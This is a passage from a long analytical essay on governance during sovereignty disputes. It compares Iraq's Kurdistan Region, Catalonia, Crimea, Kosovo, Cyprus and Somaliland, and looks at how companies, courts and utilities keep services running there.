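Iraq's 2018 budget, passed in March, lowered the region's share from 17 to 12.67 percent. Since Baghdad had been paying almost nothing, the cut reduced what the KRG could claim more than what it received. That same month al-Abadi resumed some salary payments, and he lifted the flight ban after the KRG accepted federal supervision at the airports. By then the Federal Supreme Court had annulled the referendum, the KRG had said it would respect the court's ruling against secession, and Barzani had given up the presidency.

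### Replacing ministers or sending troops

Madrid could take over the Catalan government by replacing about 260 people because the other staff kept working for whoever held the minister's powers. This required a constitutional procedure, a Senate majority, and a workforce used to Spanish law and Spanish money. Catalonia's lack of an army also helped. There was still some threat of force, since thousands of extra national police stayed in the region until late December and officials knew they were there.

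Baghdad could not have removed the Kurdish government in Erbil the way Madrid removed Catalonia's. Iraq's constitution has no equivalent of Spain's Article 155, and the KRG had its own payroll, border staff and soldiers. If al-Abadi had dismissed the region's ministers, they would probably have ignored him, as Karim did in Kirkuk. But Kirkuk had never formally left the federal administration, so once troops held the city, Baghdad could replace Karim almost as easily as Madrid had replaced Puigdemont.

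Residents suffered far more in Iraq than in Catalonia. Generalitat de Catalunya's *Els efectes de la intervenció de l'Administració General de l'Estat* (2018), the restored Catalan government's account of direct rule, is hostile to the intervention. According to a summary from Generalitat de Catalunya (2018), 46 legislative initiatives lapsed and the region could not challenge direct rule in court. An early election would have ended most of those bills anyway. The frozen grants are a better example of harm. The government claimed that they affected more than a thousand social organisations, ElNacional.cat reported. In Iraq, dozens of fighters died and, by UN estimates, about 180,000 people fled their homes, though many soon returned. Some Kurds in Tuz Khurmatu came back to looted or burned houses. For five and a half months, patients and students who needed to travel abroad had to go through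 Baghdad.

Direct rule in Catalonia was designed to be temporary. The same parties then returned to power, and Torra's government recreated several of the bodies that Madrid had abolished, including most of the region's offices abroad. Prison terms and lost careers were harder to undo. In Iraq, al-Abadi could lift the flight ban with one order, but the KRG's loss of Kirkuk lasted. Madrid regained control of the Catalan administration but did not change the majority in the Catalan parliament. Baghdad gained territory and oil, but the KRG kept its ministries, most of its forces and the border posts.

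### Baghdad and Erbil in late 2026

Nine years later, Baghdad was still trying to gain control of the border posts. The oil dispute had meanwhile moved to the courts, and in 2022 the Federal Supreme Court ruled the region's oil and gas law unconstitutional. In 2023 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ordered Turkey to pay Iraq about $1.5 billion for taking Kurdish oil without Baghdad's permission (Reuters' *What are the disputes between Iraq's federal government and Kurdistan region?* (2026)). The pipeline then closed, and the KRG lost its independent exports without fighting. Exports resumed in 2025 under federal oversight.

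That arrangement was already under strain in October 2026. *Baghdad starts top-up payments to KRG oil companies* (Van Heuvelen, 2026) reported that Baghdad had begun paying companies whose contracts it had once sued to cancel, but that a new dispute over the KRG's share threatened the export deal. By then, public employees in the region had faced repeated salary delays for 12 years.

On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi ordered the federal Border Ports Commission to take over every border crossing in the Kurdistan Region. He also required the oil ministry's approval for the region's oil exports, and gave the ministry the oilfields that Kurdish forces still guarded outside the region, in Kirkuk, Nineveh, Salahuddin and Diyala. He described this as a campaign against smuggling. For the Kurdistan Regional Government, it meant losing control of its borders, which it had never conceded.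 The region had run them itself for more than three decades, as Amwaj Media's *Zaidi "Orders Greater Federal Authority in Iraqi Kurdistan"* (2026) pointed out.

The Federal Supreme Court backed al-Zaidi the next day. It ruled that federal troops could secure all of Iraq's international borders, including those in the region, and that the KRG's authority covered only the land it had administered on 19 March 2003. The KRG's cabinet called the order "an attempt to return Iraq to a centralized regime", and on 26 November thousands of people protested in Erbil.

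The Kurdish parties were hardly more united than in 2017. The PUK had left the KDP-led government on 5 November and threatened to set up a parallel administration, and the region had not formed a new cabinet since its elections in October 2024. Yet Martany and Abdul-Zahra found that al-Zaidi's order united the rivals against Baghdad, and also reported that he had sent army units to Kirkuk and other provinces.

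The Iraqi and Kurdish regional governments agreed on three of four disputed issues at a meeting in Baghdad on 1 December. The attendees included Bafel Talabani, now the PUK's president, and Hadi al-Ameri, whose Badr Organisation had taken part in the advance on Kirkuk. According to *Baghdad, Erbil Reach Partial Agreement on Kurdistan Disputes* (Lee, 2026), both governments accepted the constitution as the supreme reference and promised to comply with court rulings. A committee with members from both Kurdish parties will monitor the agreement.

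Baghdad did not publish the details of its agreement with the Kurdistan Region or a timetable for it, according to Al-Anba's *الحكومة العراقية تعلن الاتفاق مع إقليم كردستان على تسوية ثلاث قضايا خلافية* (2026). Accounts of the contents differ. İhlas Haber Ajansı's *Bağdat ile Erbil dört sorundan üçünde uzlaştı, petrol, gaz ve bütçede uzlaşıldı* (2026) listed oil, gas and the budget as settled. Masrour Barzani, the KRG's prime minister, reported progress on the border gates and the transfer of oil wells, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Mesrur Barzani, Bağdat ile görüşmelerde birçok konuda uzlaşı sağlandığını söyledi* (2026).

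The fourth issue is whether the Iraqi army may deploy along the borders that the KRG controls. The Federal Supreme Court had ruled in Baghdad's favour six days before the meeting, but Kurdish forces were still at the border. On 3 December, *Iraq power struggle escalates as Baghdad and Erbil exchange heated words* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported Masoud Barzani's response that the region "will not submit" to unconstitutional decisions.

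## How do companies and international bodies treat disputed territories?

The foreign airlines that stopped flying to Erbil in 2017 faced two governments, in Baghdad and Erbil. Companies in Crimea faced three governments: Russia controlled the peninsula, Ukraine had legal title to it, and the United States, where most of the big technology firms are based, soon banned most business there.

### Which services left Crimea?

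President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13685 on 19 December 2014. It banned trade in goods, services and technology with Crimea, and new American investment there, according to a summary by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The EU published its own restrictions the same day. These included bans on investment, certain tourist activities and helping with oil and gas exploration in the Black Sea, according to the law firm Steptoe.

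American firms had until 1 February 2015 to withdraw from Crimea. Visa and MasterCard did so within a week of the order, and told The Moscow Times (2014) that the sanctions left them no choice. A Russian minister said that neither company had operated in Crimea since the March referendum, according to TASS's *Visa says suspends servicing Crimean banks over US sanctions*. If he was right, the companies had already chosen to leave before the order gave them a legal reason.

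Apple closed the accounts of Crimean app developers, stopped shipments and blocked downloads. Global Voices (2015) reported that Google shut its app store and advertising accounts there, and that PayPal and the games company Valve blocked their services. Amazon also left Crimea, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

It is harder to tell whether companies were following the law or making their own choice when they restricted free services. The order banned exports of services whether or not the user paid, but the statute behind it exempts some personal communications, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the ban covered a free chat app. Google kept Gmail, Search and Maps running in Crimea, but it told developers in a notice published by Kyiv Post that it was ending access to free apps as well as paid ones. Apple also blocked free apps.

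The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that such sanctions often harm the people they are meant to help. EFF and others asked the Treasury for an exception, which it granted on 22 May 2015. The exception, OFAC's *General License No. 9*, allows Americans to provide free, widely available services for personal communication, such as email, chat and social networks, and the software they need. A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2015) permitted the matching software exports. The licence excludes commercial web hosting, domain name registration and dedicated satellite links. Since then, companies that withhold ordinary free messaging apps from Crimea have mostly done so by choice.

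Companies can still refuse transactions that sanctions rules allow. OFAC's *General License No. 6* lets Americans send personal, non-commercial money transfers to Crimea, but they need someone willing to process them. In January 2015, 9to5Google quoted a notice in which Google said it could not pay anyone in Crimea because almost all international banks had stopped making payments there.

The withdrawals hurt developers much more than ordinary users. Users could often get their apps back by changing the location in their profile, but this was harder for developers because most of them worked for American or European clients. One former producer at a local firm told reporters that the industry was dying, if not already dead. A developer thought most people had hardly noticed, because prices had doubled or tripled and they had more urgent worries.

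### Whose border does the map show?

In April 2014, Google's Russian map separated Crimea from the rest of Ukraine with a solid line, which it uses for international borders, while its other maps used a dotted line (Chappell, 2014, *Google Maps Displays Crimean Border Differently In Russia, U.S*). A magazine journalist told the American radio network NPR, in an interview that WGBH published, that Google had more than 30 national versions of its maps by then. National Geographic marked the border but shaded Crimea differently from both Russia and Ukraine, while Rand McNally followed the US State Department.

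Google told Fortune (2019) that its local versions follow local law on names and borders. Russian law could dictate what Google's Russian users saw, but it did not require the dotted line that Google used everywhere else.

In November 2019, Apple showed Crimea's capital as "Simferopol, Crimea, Russia" to reporters in Moscow, but showed no country to users in Kyiv and in Crimea itself, according to Euronews' *Apple appears to have caved to Russian demands to label annexed Crimea* (2019). Apple told Reuters that a new Russian law required the change for Russian users and that it had changed nothing elsewhere, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. But Apple chose to leave the country off the label outside Russia, and it chose to stay in the Russian market. Apple later began showing Crimea as part of Ukraine to users outside Russia, and iMore's *Apple now labels Crimea as part of Ukraine, but not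 in Russia* connects the change with Russia's invasion.

Companies show different maps to different audiences to keep both governments content, but screenshots let people on each side see the other's version. In 2019, Ukraine's foreign minister, Vadym Prystaiko, publicly accused Apple of not giving a damn about his country's pain. Ukrainians objected to the version shown in Russia, even though their own had not changed.

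### Who limited Starlink?

Ukraine's forces came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet after the 2022 invasion. According to Snopes (2023), Walter Isaacson said that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet because he thought the attack would cause a major war. Isaacson said the Ukrainians had thought coverage there was already on, but it never had been. With this account, he soon corrected his 2023 biography of Musk, which had described Musk cutting coverage during the attack.

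Musk then said that sanctions barred SpaceX from switching on the service in Crimea without US government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to do it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea*. The rules partly support him. The 2015 licence excludes dedicated satellite links, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 C.F.R. § 589.516*, which allows mail to Crimea, does not authorise the sale of satellite capacity. These rules explain why Starlink was off by default, but not why Musk refused to turn it on, since the government can license exceptions and, on Isaacson's account, he turned the request down because of his own view of the war.

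Reuters reported that Musk ordered staff to cut Starlink over areas of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that the cut left surveillance drones dark and disrupted long-range artillery (summarised in Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025)). Sanctions are a poor explanation for the order, because the areas included parts of the Kherson region, which the American embargo on Crimea did not cover. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is accurate, a private company decided where one side in a war could communicate.

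By 2026 Russian forces were using Starlink as well. Ukraine introduced a whitelist after a Russian drone guided through Starlink circled over Kyiv for hours in January. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, explains that Ukraine lists the terminals that may operate, and SpaceX permits or blocks them on its network. A Russian agent then registered more than 1,000 terminals, so SpaceX could enforce the list correctly and still connect Russian forces.

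According to Ukrainian officials, SpaceX stopped Starlink terminals from working above about 160 kilometres an hour in mid-October. Service returned to normal on 24 October. In November the limit came back in Russian-occupied territory, this time on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limit stopped Ukraine's interceptors from catching jet-powered drones. He also argued that to restrict service in occupied territory is to begin "partially recognising the temporarily occupied territories as not ours", as translated in The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps* (2026). SpaceX denied having changed anything.

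Nobody has established who decided to limit Starlink in occupied parts of Ukraine. Zelensky told the BBC in late November that the service worked normally in territory Ukraine held but not in occupied areas. He said SpaceX had applied the limit technically, but he did not know who had made the political decision, and each side he asked named the other (Хартия'97's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026)). In 24 Канал's *"Це цирк": ветеран розкритикував Маска за блокування Starlink над Кримом* (2026), a retired Ukrainian major complained that Starlink was still off over Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. He said SpaceX refers to the Pentagon, the Pentagon to the State Department, and the State Department to Musk. It is therefore impossible to say whether the November limit was required by law, resulted from informal pressure or was the company's own choice, and a government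 that wants to challenge it does not know whom to challenge.

### Has Crimea's treatment changed?

The formal rules had changed little by late 2026. In February, the US Code of Federal Regulations still listed the exception for free internet services to the "Crimea Region of Ukraine" under *Exportation of certain services and software incident to internet-based communications*. Google still refuses advertisers in Crimea, citing US sanctions. It removed Syria from its list of excluded places in August 2025, PPC Land reported, so it has revised the list and kept Crimea on it.

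In November 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping adopted a "peace declaration". Finland's president said a provision on Ukraine had been removed at Washington's request, according to Meduza's *Ukraine clause dropped from Trump, Putin, and Xi’s ‘peace declaration’* (2026). In December, Lenta.ru cited a Washington Post report that American and Russian envoys had discussed turning Crimea into a luxury resort. Americans could not legally invest in such a resort unless Washington first changed or waived its 2014 ban.

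### How can an international body avoid deciding what is a state?

Many bodies use another organization's list of countries. When Jon Postel set out the rules for internet domains in 1994, he wrote that the office assigning them was "not in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country". The office would give a national domain to any territory with a two-letter code from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO takes its country names from the United Nations. Kosovo has no official ISO code and therefore no national domain, and its government's websites use rks-gov.net.

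The list still favors one side, even though each office in this chain can truthfully say that it only copies the one before. Taiwan has its own internet domain, .tw, but its ISO entry reads "Taiwan, Province of China", following UN usage. Taiwan sued ISO in Switzerland over the wording in 2007, and in 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the civil courts had no jurisdiction.

Other bodies admit members that are not states. The World Trade Organization accepts any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, which let Taiwan join in 2002. A third party can also sign agreements for a disputed territory, as the UN mission in Kosovo did when it signed a regional trade agreement on Kosovo's behalf in 2006. The mission could then keep representing Kosovo at meetings where Serbia refused to sit with a Kosovar minister.

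These methods don't work where members must vote on admission. Kosovo's applications had different results because of who was voting, not because anything had changed in Kosovo. It joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 2009, but in 2015 it fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed to join UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

In February 2012, Kosovo and Serbia agreed on status-neutral wording for regional meetings. Kosovo's name would appear with an asterisk leading to a footnote, which stated that the name was without prejudice to positions on status. The footnote cited both a Security Council resolution that Serbia relied on and the International Court of Justice opinion that Kosovo relied on, so each government could interpret the wording in its own way. However, they had not agreed on how to display the footnote. Within weeks, Kosovo's delegates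 walked out of a conference in Belgrade because the organisers had printed the text of the footnote, not just the asterisk, on their nameplate.

### Who directs aircraft over Cyprus and Somalia?

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has sovereignty over its airspace and decides which airports international flights may use. Turkish troops have held the north of Cyprus since 1974, and only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus. The Republic of Cyprus, whose government sits in the south, has never approved the north's airport at Ercan. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal upheld Britain's refusal to license direct flights there, because a licence would have breached Cyprus's rights under the convention.

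Airlines therefore go through a recognised neighbour. Flights between Britain and Ercan stop in Turkey, so on paper each journey is two flights. For years passengers could stay in their seats during the stop, but in 2017 Britain decided that those coming from Ercan must get off with their luggage, pass security again and board another aircraft. The stop in Turkey had solved the problem of legal authority over the airport, but British inspectors still had no way to check security at Ercan.

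Disputed authority is more dangerous in air traffic control. The world's airspace is divided into flight information regions, each managed by a control centre, and their boundaries are supposed to be based on safety, not sovereignty. Nicosia, in the south, is the recognised centre for the airspace around Cyprus, but a separate centre at Ercan also directs aircraft over the north. Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, so controllers in Ankara pass southbound flights to Ercan. Pilots' associations have warned for decades that two centres with no direct line between them are directing aircraft in the same airspace.

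Somalia's state collapsed in 1991. From 1996 a UN-backed body controlled Somali airspace from Nairobi, so airlines could pay their overflight fees without deciding who ruled in Mogadishu or Hargeisa. The dispute returned when the UN prepared to give control back, and Somaliland banned UN flights in protest in May 2013. In July the governments of Somalia and Somaliland agreed in Istanbul to create a joint air traffic board based in Hargeisa.

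This was a sensible technical agreement, but the board never started work, and Mogadishu took over the control centre alone in December 2017. In January 2024, soon after Ethiopia signed a deal with Somaliland on access to the sea, Somali controllers turned back an Ethiopian Airlines flight bound for Hargeisa. In the following weeks, crews crossing the north reported conflicting instructions from rival controllers on the same frequency, which left pilots little time to decide whom to obey.

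A similar idea worked better over Kosovo. NATO controlled its upper airspace after the 1999 war and kept it closed to civilian flights. Since 2014, Hungarian controllers in Budapest have guided airliners through it. Neither Serbia nor Kosovo had to take instructions from the other. They also did not have to run the service jointly, unlike Somalia and Somaliland under the Istanbul agreement.

### Letters, telephone numbers and bank transfers

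Northern Cyprus does not belong to the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency through which postal services exchange mail, but Turkey does. A letter to Northern Cyprus should therefore carry the address "Mersin 10, Turkey". Mersin is a port on the Turkish coast, and the number 10 marks mail that Turkish postal workers should send on to Northern Cyprus. A letter addressed to "Northern Cyprus" may go to the south of the island or back to the sender.

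Somaliland had no such neighbour. Somalia was formally responsible for its international mail, but Somalia's postal links with the world stopped in 1991 and officially resumed only in 2013. Somaliland had a functioning government in Hargeisa for most of that time, but its residents relied largely on couriers and travellers to carry their mail.

Northern Cyprus also uses a Turkish area code for its telephones. Before Kosovo had its own code, its landlines kept Serbia's +381, while one mobile company rented numbers under Monaco's +377 and another under Slovenia's +386, which cost Kosovo's operators millions of euros in fees. Serbia accepted a separate code for Kosovo under agreements that the EU brokered in 2013 and 2015, and the International Telecommunication Union assigned +383 in December 2016. Kosovo's leaders celebrated this as a mark of statehood, while Serbian officials said that the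 code merely described a geographical area.

Banks also needed a country code for Kosovo. ISO leaves some two-letter codes free for users to define, and the European Commission and the SWIFT payment network use one of these, XK, for Kosovo. Because XK is not on the official ISO list, programmers who copy that list into a payment form leave Kosovo out, usually unintentionally.

A code is of little use without a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf. Northern Cypriot banks mostly make international payments through banks in Turkey. Somaliland depends on money-transfer companies, chiefly Dahabshiil, which need accounts with banks abroad. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil that it would close the company's account. Barclays cited the risk of money laundering, for which regulators had recently fined other banks heavily, though no sanctions required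 the closure. Dahabshiil won an injunction in London in November, and the two settled the following year. Barclays did not cite Somaliland's lack of recognition, but it is easier for a bank to drop a company from a territory with no recognised regulator to vouch for it.

### Does dealing with a de facto government reward it?

The Republic of Cyprus argues that direct flights to Ercan would reward an occupation. Tourists would bring money to the authorities in the north, some of it through hotels built on land that Greek Cypriots lost in 1974, and Turkish Cypriot leaders would have less reason to seek a settlement. Ukraine makes a similar case about Crimea. Each commercial dealing may be small, but people get used to a territory that has flights, card payments and its name on the map, and foreign governments may eventually find it odd to withhold recognition.

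The legal risk of dealing with unrecognised authorities is often exaggerated. Recognition depends on a government's intention, and governments regularly deal with bodies they say they don't recognise. The duty not to recognise conquests limits governments far more in Crimea and Northern Cyprus than in Somaliland. A stronger objection is that overflight fees, customs duties and taxes pay for police and soldiers even if the payer doesn't recognise the authority collecting them.

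Supporters of dealing with de facto authorities reply that isolation hurts people who did not draw the border and pushes them towards the one state that will deal with them. Alexander Cooley and Lincoln Mitchell argued in 2010 that shunning Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the 1990s, was deepening its dependence on Russia. They proposed engagement without recognition. When American firms left Crimea, one of the few options for developers there was to move their work to servers in Russia. Russia also built a domestic card system, Mir, which American companies cannot switch off. But Russia had annexed Crimea before the firms left, so keeping PayPal would probably not have weakened the peninsula's ties to Russia.

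Cyprus offers a better test of whether isolation encourages a settlement. In April 2004, 65 percent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted a UN plan to reunite the island, and 76 percent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. EU governments promised to end the Turkish Cypriots' isolation. The European Commission proposed direct trade with the north, but Cyprus, which had joined the EU a week after the vote, blocked it. Isolation may have encouraged Turkish Cypriots to vote yes, since reunification would have brought the north into the EU. But isolation works as an incentive only if the people who respond to it are rewarded, and Turkish Cypriots got very little for their vote.

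The exceptions that have lasted tend to serve residents while keeping official business away from the disputed authorities. The American licence for Crimea allows free email but not commercial hosting. A 2004 EU regulation lets Turkish Cypriot producers sell goods to the south with certificates from their chamber of commerce, a private body that the Commission authorised in place of the north's officials. The objection about money remains, because the producers still pay taxes in the north.

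Residents may also refuse help that seems to decide the dispute against them. From 2011 Georgia offered people in Abkhazia and South Ossetia "status-neutral" travel documents. These bore no Georgian flag or coat of arms, but they carried Georgia's country code so that border scanners could read them. The Abkhaz authorities rejected the documents, and few residents applied.

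## How do services keep running while sovereignty is disputed?

People in Abkhazia marry, have children and inherit houses under an authority that almost no government recognises. If foreign courts treated everything that authority did as void, those marriages and inheritances would be void too. Judges have mostly avoided this by treating an unlawful government's everyday acts as valid while denying its right to govern.

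### The Namibia exception

South Africa governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate and stayed on after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The International Court of Justice (1971) advised that South Africa's presence was illegal and that other states must not make treaties with it concerning Namibia, send consuls there, or enter into dealings that "may entrench its authority over the Territory". But the judges did not want this to deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation. They said South Africa's official acts in Namibia were invalid, except those that could not be ignored without harming the inhabitants, such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages. Scholars usually call this the Namibia exception, as Daloia (2024) notes in *Les juges nationaux et la CourEDH comme juges internes*.

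The judges also held that South Africa remained liable for what it did in Namibia, because liability depends on physical control of a territory, not legal title to it. A government with no right to rule a territory therefore still has duties there.

Thirty years later, in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights extended the exception to local courts. People must normally try the courts of the state they are complaining about before going to the European court. Turkey, which the judges held responsible for Northern Cyprus, argued that Greek Cypriots living there should use the north's courts first. Cyprus replied that an unlawful occupation could not produce courts "established by law". By ten votes to seven, the judges accepted Turkey's argument in principle, though they would check in each case whether the local courts offered a real remedy. "Life goes on in the territory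 concerned for its inhabitants," they wrote. They also saw a contradiction in blaming Turkey for not providing remedies while insisting that any it provided would be void.

The exception has limits. In the Namibia case, Judge Federico de Castro distinguished private rights, such as marriages, land registrations and civil judgments, from an unlawful government's dealings in public property and concessions. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights refused to give effect to a clause in northern Cyprus's constitution that took a Greek Cypriot woman's land without compensation.

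Even so, the exception, which was meant to protect a territory's inhabitants, has come to cover people who no longer live there. In 2010 the court required Greek Cypriots who had lost property in the north to apply first to a compensation commission that the northern authorities had set up. Many of these owners had fled south in 1974 and got nothing from the north's everyday administration, yet they now had to deal with the authorities they blamed for their loss.

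### Texas v. White and the de facto officer

American judges had faced the same problem after the Civil War. Texas's secessionist government had sold US bonds belonging to the state to pay for wartime supplies, and its postwar government sued to get them back. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that Texas had never legally left the Union. But the state still had a working government throughout the war, and the Court said that this government's acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" were generally valid, including those concerning marriage, inheritance, property transfers and compensation for injuries. Acts supporting the rebellion were generally void. The bond sale was one of these, so Texas won.

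The judges in *Texas v. White* declined to define exactly which acts of a secessionist government are valid, and their approach does not always give the same result as the Namibia exception. If a secessionist government sells public land to a farmer and spends the money on rifles, the sale supports the rebellion, which counts against its validity under *Texas v. White*. Under the Namibia exception, a court would also have to consider how voiding the sale would affect the family that has since built a house there.

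The de facto officer doctrine deals with a narrower problem, a defect in an official's appointment. If someone holds a lawful office and appears to have been properly appointed, their acts bind the public even if the appointment later proves invalid. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court explained that letting people challenge an officer's title every time they dealt with one would cause "endless confusion".

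But the bondholder in that case lost. A Tennessee law of 1867 had replaced a county's governing court with a new board of commissioners, which issued bonds to buy railway shares. Tennessee's supreme court later ruled the law unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court concluded that the office of commissioner had never existed, and that nobody can be a de facto officer without an office to fill. The county owed nothing on the bondholder's 29 bonds, even though it had been paying interest on the whole issue for years.

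If a seceding region appoints a new registrar to an existing registry, this doctrine would probably protect the couples she marries. If the region creates a new registry instead, those couples would have to rely on the broader rule in *Texas v. White*. A region that keeps the old offices therefore gives its residents better legal protection than one that replaces all those offices to mark its independence.

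### What can an official refuse under occupation?

When a foreign army controls the region, the law of occupation applies too. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to maintain public order and civil life, and to respect existing laws unless "absolutely prevented". Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, existing criminal laws and courts continue, though the occupier may suspend laws that threaten its security or conflict with the convention. The convention also requires the occupier to do what it can to supply food and medicine and to keep hospitals running.

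Russia, which claims Crimea as its own territory, replaced Ukrainian law there with Russian law. In June 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that this was incompatible with the law of occupation, and that the courts applying Russian law in Crimea were not "established by law". This judgment can be reconciled with the Court's tolerance of northern Cyprus's courts if the exception helps residents who rely on an unlawful authority's acts but does not let the authority defend itself by citing its own laws.

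Under Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupier may not punish or coerce officials or judges who "abstain from fulfilling their functions for reasons of conscience". Belgium proposed the article in 1949, after occupiers in the Second World War had pushed officials into working against their own governments. Under the article, a Ukrainian judge in Crimea could lawfully have stepped down instead of giving judgments in Russia's name.

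Officials' right to resign on principle is limited. The occupier can dismiss any official. It can also compel adults to do work needed for public utilities, food, shelter, transport or health, or for its own army, as long as they do not have to take part in military operations. A water engineer who resigns on principle may therefore have to return to the same job, but a propaganda official cannot be forced back. The occupier can require police officers to investigate ordinary crime but not to fight lawful resistance forces.

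Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention applies only under foreign occupation, so it did not help Catalan civil servants in 2017. An official in a peaceful secession crisis has to rely on whatever right to resign or object she has under domestic law.

### The US mail in the seceding states

South Carolina seceded on 20 December 1860, but the United States kept delivering mail there until 31 May 1861. In his inaugural address in March, Lincoln promised to continue the service unless secessionists "repelled" it, according to *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor Secession* (The Journal of the Civil War Era, 2018). Congress had passed a law in February that allowed the Post Office to stop deliveries on unsafe routes.

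The Confederacy created its own post office department in February 1861 and put John Reagan in charge of it in March. At first, Reagan told local postmasters to carry on under US authority and to keep sending their accounts and receipts to Washington. In his *Report of the Postmaster-General to the President* of 29 April, he noted that the law allowed him to keep existing postmasters in service. Postmasters in Alabama therefore kept selling US stamps on behalf of the US government for seven weeks after the bombardment of Fort Sumter, even though the Confederacy was at war with the United States.

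Reagan chose 1 June for the Confederate takeover of the mail. In the Confederate Post Office Department's *Circular Letter No. 4*, dated 20 May, he instructed postmasters to keep the US mailbags, locks, keys and stamping tools for the Confederacy. Lincoln's postmaster general, Montgomery Blair, ended US postal service in the seceded states on 31 May. From the next day, northern letters addressed there went to the Dead Letter Office, though letters from the South could still reach northern post offices by other carriers, according to Roth (2021).

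Customers paid more under the Confederate post, which charged 5 cents to carry a half-ounce letter up to 500 miles, compared with the earlier rate of 3 cents for up to 3,000 miles, according to USPS, the modern US postal service. Washington redesigned its stamps because southern postmasters still had large stocks of the old ones. Blair's order did not follow state lines exactly. Virginia had seceded, but the loyal counties in the west of the state would keep their service, according to a letter printed in the Wheeling Intelligencer's *About the Mails* on 5 June 1861.

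The arrangement lasted because both sides wanted mail service to continue and neither made postmasters renounce the other government. Until the end of May, each postmaster also had only one department to send his receipts to.

### Kosovo's unpaid electricity and Europe's slow clocks

Generators in power stations from Portugal to Poland turn in step, and the current they produce alternates 50 times a second. If customers use more power than the stations supply, all the generators slow down slightly. Many oven clocks and radio alarms keep time by counting the cycles, so they slow down too.

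In early 2018, clocks that keep time by the frequency of the electricity grid ran slow across 25 European countries. *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), a statement by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, traced the problem to Kosovo and Serbia. Between mid-January and 6 March, the grid received 113 gigawatt-hours too little energy, and the clocks fell nearly six minutes behind. The shortfall averaged less than 100 megawatts over about 50 days, roughly the output of one small power station. It lowered the average frequency from the standard 50 cycles per second to about 49.996, which makes a clock lose seven seconds a day.

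Balkan Green Energy News reported in *EU TSOs measures kick off amid fresh frequency deviations* that the grid operators of Serbia and Kosovo blamed each other. Serbia's operator said Kosovo's was taking power it had not contracted for. Kosovo's operator said the problem lay in the north, where some 40,000 Serbs refused to pay electricity bills to the Kosovo authorities. Both accounts can be true. Customers in the rest of Kosovo covered the north's consumption through their own bills until a court stopped the practice in 2017, after which nobody paid for it. Serbia regarded Kosovo's grid as part of its own but would not make up the shortfall.

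According to Agence Europe's *Frequency deviation problems in European electricity network*, ENTSO-E reported on 8 March that the deviation had stopped. The system was back to normal by 3 April, but the deviations had started again by 9 July. Grid operators then took measures to keep the clocks within 60 seconds of the right time, according to ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2018). These measures hid the symptom, but the missing energy still affected the frequency in January 2019, as ENTSO-E (2019) acknowledged.

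Engineers kept northern Kosovo supplied with electricity for two decades although no one had settled who ruled it, but they could not balance the accounts until someone decided who owed the money. "You need to solve it politically and then technically," an ENTSO-E official told the Associated Press (2018). In 2020 ENTSO-E agreed to treat Kosovo's grid as a control area separate from Serbia's. In 2022 Kosovo licensed a Serbian-owned company to supply and bill the north.

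### Nicosia's sewers

Nicosia, the capital of Cyprus, has been divided since 1974, but a sewage plant in the north has served both halves of the city since 1980. Much of the city's sewage runs downhill to the plant, which Greek Cypriots call Mia Milia and Turkish Cypriots call Haspolat. The two sides' mayors, Lellos Demetriades and Mustafa Akıncı, founded it and set aside the question of recognition.

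In April 2014 their successors opened a replacement sewage plant. The EU paid a third of its €29 million cost. The plant can treat 30,000 cubic metres a day from 270,000 people, about a quarter of the island's population (AFP's *Cyprus opens sewage plant in rare cross-communal effort* (2014)). The UN Development Programme managed the construction, so the two sides did not have to sign contracts with each other.

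Reusing the clean water has proved much harder than treating the sewage. The plant can produce ten million cubic metres a year, according to the Council of Europe Development Bank's *Pooling efforts for cleaner water* (2019). The island is short of water, yet most of the plant's output has run into a river. Cyprus Mail's *Politics blocks water lifeline* (2025) reported that about ten kilometres of pipe would connect the plant to an existing facility in the south. In December 2025, after the two communities' leaders met, a member of the joint environment committee said there was a political commitment to go ahead but still no contract (Cyprus Mail's *Mia Milia plant back on agenda as leaders revisit stalled deal* (2025)). Politis' *The Shared Water Project That Outlived Cyprus's Division* describes a pipeline now set to carry some of the water south.

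The two sides don't dispute who owns sewage, because neither wants it. Once it is treated, the water can be sold, and a supply contract needs a seller, so the two sides may then dispute who owns it.

Electricity has crossed the dividing line in Cyprus in both directions. Power stations in the south supplied the north for about two decades after 1974, largely without payment. In July 2011 an explosion wrecked the south's biggest power station, and the south bought electricity from the north for several months. The two communities' chambers of commerce arranged the sale.

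### Which functions can continue without taking a side?

A service can continue without taking a side if its staff would do the same work whichever government won, as a pump operator would. A recruiting officer's work does take a side, because every conscript joins one army and may have to fight the other. Most public work includes some tasks of each kind.

| Function | Can continue | Takes a side |
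|---|---|---|
| Water and sewerage | Pumping, treatment, repairs | Selling the works or changing who receives the fees |
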